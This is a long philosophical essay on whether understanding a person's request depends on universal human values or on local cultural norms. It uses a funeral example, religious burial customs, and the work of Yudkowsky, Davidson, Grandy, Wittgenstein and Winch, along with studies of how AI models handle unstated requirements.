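# Interpreting a Person's Request: Universal Human Values or Local Cultural Norms

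## What a request leaves unsaid

Interpreting a request means working out what the person wants. People put only a small part of that into words, and whoever carries out the request has to supply the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether the rest comes from values that all humans share, the norms of the person's culture, profession and social circle, some mixture of these, or the individual alone. The disagreement now matters in practice because AI systems write, book and buy things on people's instructions.

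A woman rings a funeral director and says, "Arrange my father's funeral." The director will ask her for a name, an address and a budget. He will also follow many conditions that neither of them mentions, and if he breaks an important one, she will rightly say that he did not do what she asked. She is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf someone else, or an AI system, acts. The *background* of her request is everything she takes for granted and leaves unsaid that determines what counts as doing what she asked. The ten items below are part of that background, sorted by how many people would take the same thing for granted.

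| Unstated condition | Who shares it | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the body with respect | Nearly all humans | In what counts as respect |
| Do not put the mourners in danger | Nearly all humans | Hardly at all |
| Bury or cremate | Religion or culture | Muslims bury, Sikhs cremate, Anglicans do either |
| How soon | Religion or culture | Within a day if possible for Orthodox Jews; whenever the family chooses for most Christians |
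| Who washes the body | Religion or culture | Relatives, members of the congregation, or staff |
| Who leads the ceremony | Religion or culture | A priest, a humanist minister, a relative |
| Get the death certificate and any permits | The profession | By country |
| Store and move the body properly | The profession | By country and trade custom |
| Keep his two brothers apart at the service | The family | Other families have other quarrels |
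| No lilies | This one man, who hated them | Other men like them |

The top two rows are candidates for *universal human values*, which are things that people in nearly all known societies care about, such as staying alive, kin and fair return. Part of the dispute is whether such values exist in a form an interpreter can use. Most of the other rows are *local norms*, expectations about conduct that hold in one community and may not hold in another. A *community* here is any group whose members expect one another to know the same norms, such as a trade, a family or a religion. The daughter belongs to several communities, and she also relies on one she does not belong to when she assumes that the funeral director knows which permits are needed, since she could not list them herself.

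### The religious rows, checked

Two British guides for care staff describe the customs in the middle of the table. Public Health England's *Faith at end of life* (2016), which hospital chaplains helped prepare, covers the six largest religions in England. Gloucestershire County Council's *Guidance on multicultural issues*, adapted from two older health-service handbooks, covers more groups in less detail.

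They agree on the main rules. Muslims bury their dead, Orthodox Judaism rules out cremation, and Hindus and Sikhs cremate, except for very young children. The county council puts the limit for burying a Hindu child at five years, while Public Health England reports 27 months in some traditions and five years in others. Some rules are ones an outsider would be unlikely to guess. For example, the county council says Baha'is must bury their dead, preferably no more than an hour's journey from the place of death.

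A well-meaning stranger would do most harm by getting the timing wrong. Orthodox Jews and Muslims want burial quickly, ideally within 24 hours, and Public Health England lists slow death certificates, post-mortems, weekends and public holidays as obstacles. A funeral director serves these families well by collecting the body at once and chasing the paperwork. But prompt collection can insult some Buddhist families, who believe that a person is not fully dead until hours after the doctor has pronounced death, or in certain traditions until seven or even 49 days after. The guide therefore advises staff to keep the body as still as they can, and Gloucestershire adds that, ideally, nobody should remove it before a Buddhist priest has come.

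Professional habits can also conflict with religious practice. Hospital staff ordinarily wash and lay out a body as a last courtesy, but Gloucestershire tells them that in most cases they should not wash a Hindu's body when relatives are absent, because washing is part of the funeral rites and the family will do it later. If the woman on the phone comes from a Hindu family, the director should expect to hear from her brother, since the eldest son usually takes part in the arrangements whatever his age.

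The guides also raise some doubt about the top row. Quakers, in the county council's description, "attach little importance to the body after death". This doesn't justify mishandling a Quaker's body, but it shows that even within one county people differ in how much the body matters to them. A bigger problem with relying on the universal rows is that a director can hardly act on "treat the body with respect" until he knows whether respect means washing the body or leaving it alone.

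The table relies on the two guides only to show that variation exists, and they are reliable on that point, though neither is a work of anthropology and Public Health England disclaims any authority on doctrine. Both are equally clear that a religious label does not settle what a person wants. Public Health England cites a survey in which 56% of those who belonged to a religion, or had grown up in one, never attended services, and it tells professionals to check with each individual.

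When a Hindu dies with no family there to ask, both guides tell staff to close the eyes, straighten the limbs, leave jewellery and religious objects in place and wrap the body in a plain sheet. These instructions are a *default*, which is what an interpreter assumes when the request and its context do not settle a point. This default is cautious because it leaves as much as possible for the relatives to decide when they arrive, but not every default is cautious.

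### Already have, look up, or ask

Requests about funerals are not unusual in how much people leave out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people hired to convey complete instructions through a chat window conveyed the whole instruction 34% of the time.

The question is which rows of the table an interpreter must already have when the phone rings, and which it can look up or ask about. The interpreter must already have a row if, without that row, it would not notice that there was anything to find out, or could not make sense of the answer. The lilies don't meet this test, because the director can ask about flowers. Neither does the choice between burial and cremation, though he does need to know that families differ over it. Danger to the mourners seems different. No director asks whether the client wants the mourners to be safe, and a client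 who was asked would go to another firm. This could mean that the director holds a universal value, or only that he has learned a very widespread piece of local knowledge. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

Asking takes time, which a Muslim family may not have, and it works only for what the person can put into words. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its Claude AI models should behave, tells the models to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. But it also tells them to attend to "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer may assume that the model will not switch to another programming language. (Anthropic uses "principals" more broadly than this report does, to include the company itself and the businesses that build on its models as well as the user.)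 The document is a design brief, not evidence about how people behave, but the same problem can arise when someone briefs a decorator.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how 16 AI models handle 205 tasks in a simulated iPhone when they cannot ask the user questions. Each task had requirements that the user had not stated but that the agent could discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

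The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so that figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Stronger models have also come out since. The researchers' analysis of 156 runs in which a model met some requirements and missed others is more useful. In one recurring pattern, the agent acted on what it first saw without checking the calendar or the existing settings, where it could have found the missing fact. If that generalises, the ability to look things up is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interpreter must already know where unstated requirements tend to be found.

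The test also has to assume a particular community's expectations. To decide what a user would expect, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts confirm that each expectation was shared, and they concede that their scenarios may not represent users of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" for two aims, and the funeral example shows how they differ. *Intent alignment* means making an AI system try to do what its principal means it to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the idea its standard form in 2018, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he restated it as the AI "trying to do what you want it to do". *Value alignment* means making the system pursue what is good by human values, regardless of who is instructing it.

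Suppose the daughter wants to keep her father's partner of twenty years away from the service. An intent-aligned assistant might check that she means it and would then leave the partner off the list. A value-aligned one would weigh the partner's grief for its own sake and might refuse.

Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what the system tries to do, not on what it knows. An assistant that books a cremation for an Orthodox Jew because it believes his daughter wants one is intent-aligned, but it has still done something dreadful. Attributing the mistake to ignorance rather than bad motives matters for how hard alignment is, but it does not reduce the harm to the daughter.

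Value alignment needs an account of whose values count as human values. Intent alignment also depends on other people's values and standards, though it seems to avoid that question by focusing on one person. What the daughter means depends partly on her family's religion and on a trade's standards she has never read, so an assistant that aims only to do what she means still has to learn about both from somewhere.

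### Three senses of "require"

The claim that interpreting a request requires human values can mean that the interpreter must *know* the values, that it must *care* about them (be moved to act by them), or that its designers must have *specified* them (written them down in advance). People often switch between these meanings, and the answer in the funeral example is different for each.

A funeral director arranging an Orthodox Jewish funeral must know that cremation is forbidden, or find out in time. He doesn't need to care about the rule itself. An atheist who thinks it pointless can still follow it exactly because he wants his client to get what she asked for. The rule also doesn't need to be part of his training, since he can read a guide or call a rabbi.

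A decent funeral director knows that the mourners' safety matters and cares about it, though no manual told him so. He may not need to care about it to protect them, since a director who cared only about pleasing his client would also do so, because she wants them safe. It is less clear what that director would do in situations her wishes don't cover, or where she would never find out. People who think an interpreter must share our values focus on those cases.

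Another example is a booking system that will not release a cremation date until someone enters a medical certificate. Its designers specified the rule, and the system enforces it without understanding or caring about it.

Specifying more requirements can make a model perform worse, even though stating an unstated requirement seems to an engineer like the obvious fix. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), using prompts that included some and left out others. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement almost every time. Performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts listed more requirements. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists better, so the size of the drop matters less than the fact that adding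 requirements lowered performance at all.

When a developer moved to a newer version of a model, behaviour that the prompt left unspecified was also almost twice as likely to get sharply worse as behaviour that it spelled out. The models were much better at guessing format requirements (70.7%) than requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suspect that the format rules get built in during training because they are more universal, by which they mean common among chatbot users, not common to humanity. Still, every religious row in the funeral table is conditional in their sense, such as burial within a day if the dead man was an Orthodox Jew.

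### Four answers

Four views differ on what an interpreter needs to understand a request. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that even a small request depends on the whole of human morality, so the interpreter needs all of it. A second view is that the norms of the principal's communities are enough, so a funeral director who knows how this congregation and this family bury their dead does not also need universal values. A third is that the interpreter needs both a shared human background and a local one. The best-known model for this view is John Searle's distinction between a Background common to all humans and one that comes with a particular way of life. The fourth is that the interpreter only needs to know the individual. On this view, the father's faith, his trade and his quarrelsome brothers are clues to what his daughter wants, and a director who knew her well enough could do without them.

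## The view that interpretation takes the whole of human morality

Two different arguments lead towards this view. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky begins with what can go wrong when something powerful grants a wish. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Donald Davidson, an influential American philosopher of the late twentieth century, begins with what it takes to understand another person's words at all.

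### The burning building

A man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his elderly mother inside. He can't go in, but he owns an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of his mother, lets its scanners pick out her body, and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

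The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills the man before he can reach the button. If he had forbidden explosions, his mother would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. In a later retelling, *Value is Complex and Fragile* has the man try a dozen times and then ask for his mother to be sitting comfortably beside him within ten minutes, unharmed in body and mind. Thirteen firemen rush in at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

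A human rescuer needs none of these warnings. Yudkowsky says this is because people never consider the plans they would rate as terrible, so a request looks much safer than it is. He compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who expected selection for small groups to produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters ran that selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibals that ate immature females in particular. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves.

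The argument has four steps:

1. A request can be met in countless ways.
2. Any of the person's values might be the one that rules out a bad way of meeting it.
3. Nobody can say beforehand which values a particular request will call on.
4. So whoever grants the request safely needs all of them.

The number of ways to meet a request depends on who or what is meeting it. Yudkowsky grants this in passing when he sets aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A funeral director has perhaps a few dozen ways of getting a coffin to a church. The Outcome Pump can use any method the laws of physics allow, and most of those would never occur to the man making the wish.

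Yudkowsky uses a series of cases to support the claim that any value might matter. The man wants his mother alive and unburnt. He would rather a fireman led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, because the monster would traumatise her. He would rather she weren't taken to a desert island, away from everyone she knows. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, though he'd prefer to spare it. Yudkowsky also asks whether he would accept a convicted murderer's death or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it would matter if she had only eighteen months to live. It is hard to think of a value that couldn't matter in some such case.

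He also can't get around the problem by writing down his verdicts in advance. His brain doesn't store the sentence "blowing up a building with my mother in it is a bad idea". He reaches that verdict when he imagines the explosion. Recording a verdict for every possible course of events would take an endless lookup table, so he would need to hand over whatever produces the verdicts. Yudkowsky holds that this has a finite *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning that some shortest description exists from which one could compute every judgment the man would make, though Yudkowsky thinks it would be very long.

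The conclusion that the granter needs all the values is less secure than the three claims before it. Since the granter might need any value, it must have access to each one when it matters. Having them all from the start is one way. Another is to stop and ask, which is usually possible when planning a funeral but not during a fire. A third is to keep to ordinary methods. A rescuer who uses only doors, stairs and ladders will not blow up a gas main, whatever his values.

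Yudkowsky can reply that he was asking for a *safe* wish, one that turns out well however the granter fulfils it. That standard is fair for a device that bends probability but too strict for people. We hand our affairs every day to solicitors, decorators and funeral directors who share only some of our values, and this mostly works because their options are few and either side can contact the other. The argument therefore supports a graded view, on which an agent needs more of the person's values the more it can do and the less anyone can check it.

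### Wanting and predicting

"Needs" could mean knowing the man's values or caring about them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note on this distinction to the top of the essay. He complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he and his institute had once expected a superintelligent machine to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He says he neither held that view nor argued for it there. The essay, whose central example isn't an AI, is about the complexity of human values, which bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

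The 2007 text mostly supports him. It says that a safe genie must *share* the values that led to the wish, and doesn't address whether a genie could work them out. But the story doesn't clearly separate sharing values from understanding them, because the Outcome Pump neither understands the man nor cares about him. Much of the story is also about a user interface, so readers could understandably think the difficulty lay in communicating the wish. The story would have made the point he now says he was making if the device had understood the man perfectly but still pursued only distance from the building, and the man's mother had died just the same.

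As its author intends it, the argument is about what someone needs in order to act on the man's request, and someone who only has to work out what he meant needs very little of it. The atheist funeral director who follows an Orthodox family's rules could in principle know their whole morality without sharing it. The note also makes the essay compatible with a reply that defenders of local norms rely on, that language models already grasp a great deal of common sense. A later section discusses whether designers could build a system that wants to act on values it has already learned, which is a question about the difficulty of alignment.

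### Whose morality?

The best-known sentence in the essay is "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky describes wishes as drawn from the huge but finite structure "that is your entire morality". The first phrase could mean the morality of humankind, but the second means the morality of one person, so the two imply different sources for the missing part of a request.

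The four steps support only the second, because each is about what the man in the wheelchair would prefer. If he cared nothing for Bach, a device that protected the fugue at some harm to his mother would be serving somebody else. The famous sentence can even be read this way, since "an entire human morality" may just mean the entire morality of one human.

The essay's examples become less universal as they go on. Nearly everyone wants their mother alive and unburned, but people differ a good deal over how much the dog matters. Yudkowsky then asks whether a frozen head is a person, and whether Terri Schiavo is. Schiavo was an American woman whom doctors had diagnosed as in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Nobody could have carried out a relative's wish about her by consulting human morality in general,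 without knowing which relative was making it.

So the granter needs the whole of *this person's* morality, including the parts he shares with everyone, with his congregation, or with nobody. In the funeral example, that includes every row of the table, down to the lilies. It doesn't follow that any of it is universal. To reach values common to humanity, the argument needs a fifth step, that different people's moralities are the same in everything that requests depend on.

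*Value is Complex and Fragile* explicitly attributes the common sense and desires that people share to our "evolved psychological unity". For example, if you ask a stranger for a bike, he will assume that you want one that works, fits you and isn't made of gold.

The anecdote that opens the same piece is weak evidence against the premise it introduces. A man called Niel asked his virtual assistant, who was in India, to find him a bike he could buy that day. She sent him bikes for sale all over the world. He said it had to be in Oxford, and she sent a long list of mostly expensive ones. When he asked for something cheap, she sent children's bikes, and when he asked for a cheap one to fit a grown man, she sent bikes in need of repair. The piece treats this as a rare lapse between humans, but the assistant had the same evolved psychology as Niel, and that was not enough. Perhaps she didn't know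 what second-hand bikes are like in Oxford, or perhaps she didn't much care whether he got one.

### Does evolution supply the missing step?

Yudkowsky argued for psychological unity in its own right in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex organ or mental faculty depends on many genes working together. Suppose it needs six, and each is present independently in a tenth of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is then one in a million, and natural selection can hardly favour a combination that almost never occurs. So complex adaptations must evolve gene by gene, with each gene becoming nearly universal before the next one that depends on it can spread. He concludes that in a species that reproduces sexually, everyone has the same complex machinery, apart from differences between the sexes and the occasional mutation that breaks something, and he calls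 individual variation a "thin froth" on top.

He applies this to the brain. He says people in every known culture recognise joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of things found in all societies, such as telling stories and making promises. The section on cross-cultural research covers how reliable such surveys are.

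In the comments, readers objected to the biology. One pointed out that a gene can spread when only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm in the others. Some genes help their carriers when rare and hurt them when common, so they neither take over nor die out. The environment can also cause genetically similar animals to develop differently. These objections undermine his use of the word "necessarily", but not the broader claim that people's brains work in much the same way.

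A more serious problem is that the same machinery can produce different values. Everyone may be capable of pity while differing greatly in how much they feel and for whom. Requests often depend on these amounts, for instance on how much danger to firemen the man would accept to save his mother. People also learn much of what they care about. When a reader asked whether the argument extended to ideas, Yudkowsky appears to have replied that it did not, because people can redesign their artefacts and ideas in large jumps, with many coordinated changes at once. Burial within a day and leaving relatives to wash the body are ideas in that sense. By his own account, then, the argument does not cover most of the funeral table. It does give reason to expect that every client the director meets can grieve and take offence.

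He may never have meant the essay to do more. Another reader guessed that it was preparing the ground for a more or less objective human morality, and he replied that this wasn't its purpose. Its main lesson is that minds that did not evolve with ours need not resemble them. All human moralities look alike compared with an Outcome Pump, but a funeral director has to compare one client's morality with another's.

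### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI, had already tried to get from one person's wishes to everybody's. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Anyone who hands him box A and sees no problem hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and says that in this sense Fred wants box B.

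Reading Fred's request this way takes one fact about Fred and one about the boxes. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how far the reconstructed wish lies from what Fred would accept on hearing the explanation. In everyday life, he argues, a helper should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. This is a sensible account of how to interpret a request, and it doesn't depend on the values of humankind as a whole.

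Yudkowsky brings in humanity as a whole when he turns to what a machine with power over everyone should do. He proposes that it follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The machine should act only where those improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky considers giving each person an AI that follows their own volition instead. He rejects this as a starting point because people could later vote to replace a collective arrangement with an individual one, but could never undo an individual one. He also thinks that programmers have no right to settle the matter for everyone. These reasons concern who should decide the future, which is a question of value alignment, and they don't affect the case of Fred's box.

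Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people agree, either, but he offers grounds for hope. Some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would prefer not to have. Opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians, cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone, like Gandhi's, adds up. But he accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent. If people's extrapolated wishes proved too unpredictable, a condition he calls *spread*, he wants the proposal to fail visibly rather than force an answer. He also warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

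The fifth step's premise is therefore only a hypothesis here, and it is about idealised people. Even if it were true, it would be of little use to the funeral director. The daughter on the telephone wants a funeral that her family, as it is now, will recognise as proper, not one that they would recognise if they had grown up further together with the rest of humanity.

One passage in the paper comes closer to supporting the argument. Yudkowsky criticises people who would give an AI ten good moral rules. He says such rules make sense only to someone who is already human, because "our shared emotional psychology is an invisible background assumption in human interactions". He puts the number of drives in human psychology in the hundreds, and a list of ten would leave out nearly all of them. An AI following a rule to keep people from harm, for example, could take away their liberty. This is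 a good reason to think that human listeners bring something in common to every instruction, but not that they bring the same morality.

### Charity, and why disagreement needs agreement

Davidson reached a similar-sounding conclusion by starting from a problem about translation. His teacher, W. V. O. Quine, had imagined a translator facing a completely unknown language, with only the speakers' behavior and surroundings as evidence. Quine concluded that no single translation would be uniquely correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson developed the scenario. In his version, which he called *radical interpretation* in a 1973 paper of that name, the interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes as well as what the speaker's words mean.

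An interpreter can't find out what a speaker believes without knowing what his sentences mean, or what they mean without knowing what he believes. Suppose that a speaker says a certain sentence whenever it rains. It may mean that it is raining, but it may equally mean that the sun is shining, if he is wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's solution is for the interpreter to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and to look for meanings that fit this assumption. This is the *principle of charity*. Davidson later called the name a misnomer, since the interpreter makes the assumption because he can't begin without it, not out of kindness.

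On this view, people can disagree only if they already agree about a good deal. Davidson (2004), in the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example that a person who thinks he is seeing a snake must believe many true things about snakes, such as that they have no legs. If someone says that the snake in the grass is harmless and his companion thinks it is deadly, they disagree about a snake. But if he also turns out to think that it has six legs and is made of copper, the sensible conclusion is that he was talking about something else.

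His 1984 essay "Expressing Evaluations", reprinted in the same book, extends the method to values, by which he means every kind of wanting, cherishing or thinking right. The interpreter now starts from one sort of evidence. She can tell which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, though she understands neither. Davidson borrows a version of decision theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that gets degrees of belief out of such preferences. Nobody cares whether a tautology is true (tomorrow it will snow or it won't), so the theory can set its desirability at zero. For any sentence S the following then holds:

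prob(S) × des(S) + prob(not-S) × des(not-S) = 0

Davidson's two examples are "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". A person might want both to be true equally strongly, say by one unit each, because he thinks peace is nearly certain. But he would mind far more if the first were false. If war rates −999 for him and finding no quarter rates −1/999 (figures invented for illustration), the formula puts his confidence in peace at 99.9% and in finding the quarter at 0.1%. The interpreter then knows how confident he is of each sentence but not what either means.

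To apply the formula, the interpreter must recognise "not" and at least one tautology. Davidson shows that she can find both from patterns of preference alone, by looking for a way of joining two sentences that behaves like "not both". She then works out the grammar and connects words to the world. If the speaker becomes confident of a sentence when it rains, and more confident in a downpour than when he sees a drizzle through a dirty window, the sentence is probably about rain. In this way she works out what he means, believes and wants together.

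Until the last stage, the interpreter assumes only that the speaker's preferences form a roughly rational pattern. Davidson stresses that decision theory places "no restrictions on particular preferences". Values in the ordinary sense enter when she gives the sentences content. Suppose the speaker desperately wants a sentence to be false, and the evidence leaves open whether it means that his child is ill or that his child is asleep. The interpreter will choose illness, because that is what she would want to be false. Marcia Cavell, who edited the book, sums up Davidson's view as the claim that an interpreter "has no choice" but to fit the other person's attitudes to some degree to her own, including her values. People can disagree about values only within a shared framework. Two brothers who quarrel over whether to cremate their father, for example, both think they owe him something, and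 without that shared belief they would not be arguing about how to treat his body.

Critics can fairly object to the phrase "to some degree", since the argument doesn't specify how much. Showing that a method works also doesn't show that no other method would. Davidson says that his sequence of steps isn't how anyone learns a language. Its purpose is to prove that the evidence is sufficient. His stronger claim, that an interpreter *must* use her own values, depends on there being no fact about what someone wants beyond what the best interpretation finds. Many philosophers reject that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that his influence has waned over the past decade or more, and that his work is now criticized more often than developed.

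### A society of two

Even if Davidson's argument is sound, it doesn't show that all humans share any values. He says himself that the method "assumes a society of two". Two people need enough in common to understand each other, but what they share may differ from what either shares with a third person.

A small example shows the difference between these claims. Suppose a woman has a hundred values, and each of her ten acquaintances shares ninety of them and lacks ten that all the others have. Any two of the eleven people then have at least eighty values in common, which is plenty for conversation, yet no value is held by all eleven. So even if every pair of humans could come to understand each other, it wouldn't follow that there is any value all humans share.

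Davidson's defenders may say that real overlaps aren't scattered like this, and that the same few things (food, freedom from pain, living children) turn up in every pair. They may well be right, but that would be because of what people are like, and the evidence has to come from studying them. The principle of charity would be satisfied whether or not the same things turned up in every pair.

Davidson's condition for interpretation is also met too early to help much with requests, because he was explaining how anyone comes to understand a sentence. The funeral director understood "Arrange my father's funeral" as soon as he heard it, but still had to work out nearly all of what the client wanted. Davidson separates the literal meaning of an utterance from its force (whether it is an assertion, a question or an order), and both from the speaker's further purpose. In his example, a speaker tells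 Ellen that a pig is fat to get her to buy it, and could pursue the same end by saying "Look how fat this pig is". No rule leads from the words to the purpose. What a request leaves out mostly concerns its purpose, so the funeral director could agree with his client about what every word means, as Niel and his assistant presumably agreed about what a bike is, and still get the funeral wrong.

### Grandy's principle of humanity

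Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, proposed a rival to charity in a 1973 paper, "Reference, Meaning, and Belief". His *principle of humanity* tells the interpreter to suppose that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another, and to the world, in much the way her own are, but not necessarily that he is right. In Grandy's example, a guest at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he isn't a philosopher. A philosopher with a real martini is out in the garden, where the guest can't see him. An interpreter who attributes as many true beliefs to the guest as possible should take him to mean the man in the garden, but any sensible listener would take him to mean the man in front of him and to have made a natural mistake.

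The difference is greater when it comes to values. Left to charity alone, a hospital nurse might assume that a Hindu family wants what she would want, which is for someone to wash the body promptly and lay it out. Grandy's principle has her ask what she would want if washing the dead had been her own family's duty since before she was born. She would want the staff to leave it alone. (Davidson wasn't blind to this. He came to say that interpretation aims at understanding, and that it needs agreement of the right sort rather than as much as possible.)

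The principle of humanity requires fewer shared beliefs and values than the principle of charity, but more shared psychology. The nurse and the family need not share any values about dead bodies, but an upbringing like the family's must be able to give someone like the nurse roughly the same wishes. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives some reason to believe something close to this, that people have the same psychological mechanisms but different inputs to them. The principle of humanity and the idea of psychological unity support each other better than either supports a universal morality.

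An interpreter who follows Grandy's principle still needs facts that the principle can't supply. The nurse has to know that the washing is a family rite before she can imagine caring about it. She would not work out from the human nature she shares with a Buddhist family that she ought to leave the dead man undisturbed for several hours after the doctor has gone.

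## The view that local norms are enough

Grandy's nurse needed to know a fact about how particular people do things. Some philosophers, and more recently some AI researchers, think that an interpreter who knows enough facts of this kind does not need universal values as well.

### Whose norm excludes the dice?

Defenders of this view favour an example from a short note beside section 70 of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He need not have, and may never have thought about children and dice at all, but his complaint is still fair and nobody would accuse him of changing his mind.

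The surrounding sections explain why the gap in the order isn't a defect. Board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses have no single feature in common. They resemble one another as members of a family do, some in build and others in the colour of their eyes. A speaker can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but he usually needs none, just as tennis needs no rule about how high to throw the ball. "Stand roughly there", said with a pointing hand, works perfectly well. Wittgenstein says that an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding that someone could imagine. (The man outside the burning building had to attempt the second, because he and his device had no practices in common.)

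It is unclear from the note whether the exclusion comes from the speaker's own taste, a norm of his community that children shouldn't gamble, or something nearly universal, such as the wish of adults everywhere to keep children from harm. One way to find out is to consider the same order in a different house. At Hanukkah many Jewish families play dreidel, a game in which children spin a top to win or lose coins, nuts or chocolate, and it would be an excellent choice for an uncle told to show the children a game. The rule against playing for stakes is therefore local, and even one family may not follow it all year.

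Parents in every community would object if the uncle taught the children to throw knives at each other. If every community forbids this, then the local one does too, and an interpreter who has learned its norms already knows that it is forbidden. A defender of local norms can therefore accept that some values are universal and still hold that an interpreter who knows the local norms doesn't need to consider those values separately.

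The view that local norms are enough would be wrong if an interpreter could know all the local norms and still misunderstand requests because he lacked something people share more widely. It would also be wrong if he couldn't learn the local norms without already having something in common with the people who hold them.

### Winch and the Azande

The second possibility troubled Peter Winch, a British philosopher who applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the study of societies. His *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) is mainly about the Azande of central Africa, whose beliefs the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described. The Azande perform rites to protect their crops. If the harvest fails, they can conclude that somebody present had bad thoughts, so no failure counts as evidence against the rite.

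The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had argued that we can only explain what people in another society do by using our own standards of rationality, and by those standards the rite is a poor farming technique. Winch replies that the Azande already have farming techniques and think about them in a completely different way from the rite. He sees the rite as a way of facing the fact that the crops may fail whatever anyone does, and compares it to a Christian prayer that includes the words "if it be Thy will". If he is right, a visitor who was asked to help with the rite and brought fertiliser would have misunderstood the request.

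Winch thinks outsiders can understand another way of life, but they have to change their own concepts to do it. To study one seriously, he writes, is "necessarily to seek to extend our own". One of his examples is a report of Aboriginal Australians who carry a stick or stone that they treat as their soul and who, if they lose it, anoint their own bodies as they would a corpse. MacIntyre could make no sense of this. Winch suggests thinking of a lover who loses a lock of his beloved's hair and asks her to forgive him, or of how husbands and wives feel about losing a wedding ring. A nurse could do something similar for the Buddhist family who want their father left undisturbed. Though she has no category for a man whom the doctor has pronounced dead but who hasn't finished dying, she knows how people behave at the bedside of someone in a coma and could start from there.

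In *Giving Hostages to Irrationality?*, a sympathetic reading of Winch, Lars Hertzberg (2017) doubts that a society has anything as definite as a standard of intelligibility. He describes a foreigner coming to understand football. She might learn the rules, learn to predict what the players will do, or come to see why anyone would want to play. Only learning the rules seems to involve a standard. Seeing why people play is her own response, and Hertzberg notes that his wife played hockey at school without ever understanding why anyone would want to. He also finds a "personal" strand in Winch's later writing, the idea that local criteria take shape only as particular people apply them. This supports the view that the interpreter must know the individual.

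Winch also sets two limits to his own localism. The first is a formal one: any society with a language must have something like our concept of rationality, because saying one thing must rule out saying certain others. But this requirement doesn't settle what counts as consistent in that society, which an outsider can learn only by looking at how its people live.

The second limit is more substantive. Winch thinks that every known society has to deal with birth, death and sexual relations, which he calls *limiting notions*. They "determine the 'ethical space'" within which people can do good or evil, and *The Good and Bad in Sexual Relations* (2020) takes this phrase as its starting point. Winch credits the idea to the eighteenth-century Italian thinker Giambattista Vico, who observed that all nations have some religion, marry with solemn ceremony and bury their dead. The particular institutions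 differ greatly between societies but are central in all of them. Winch therefore advises us to ask how a puzzling foreign institution relates to birth, death and sexual relations.

Vico was wrong if he meant literally that every society buries its dead, since Hindus and Sikhs cremate theirs. Cremation is consistent with the weaker claim that every society marks a death with ceremony, but that claim gives an interpreter much less to go on. A funeral director who moved to a country he knew nothing about could be confident that a death would matter to the family and that there would be rules about the body, but he would not know what the rules were.

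Winch's limiting notions are a good candidate for what an interpreter must already have, since a funeral director who has them knows to ask before he touches the body. They don't commit him to any answer, so they are universal subjects rather than the universal values that an argument for a universal morality would need. But someone who had no idea why death matters to people could hardly learn a community's funeral customs except as a list, so Winch is not a pure localist.

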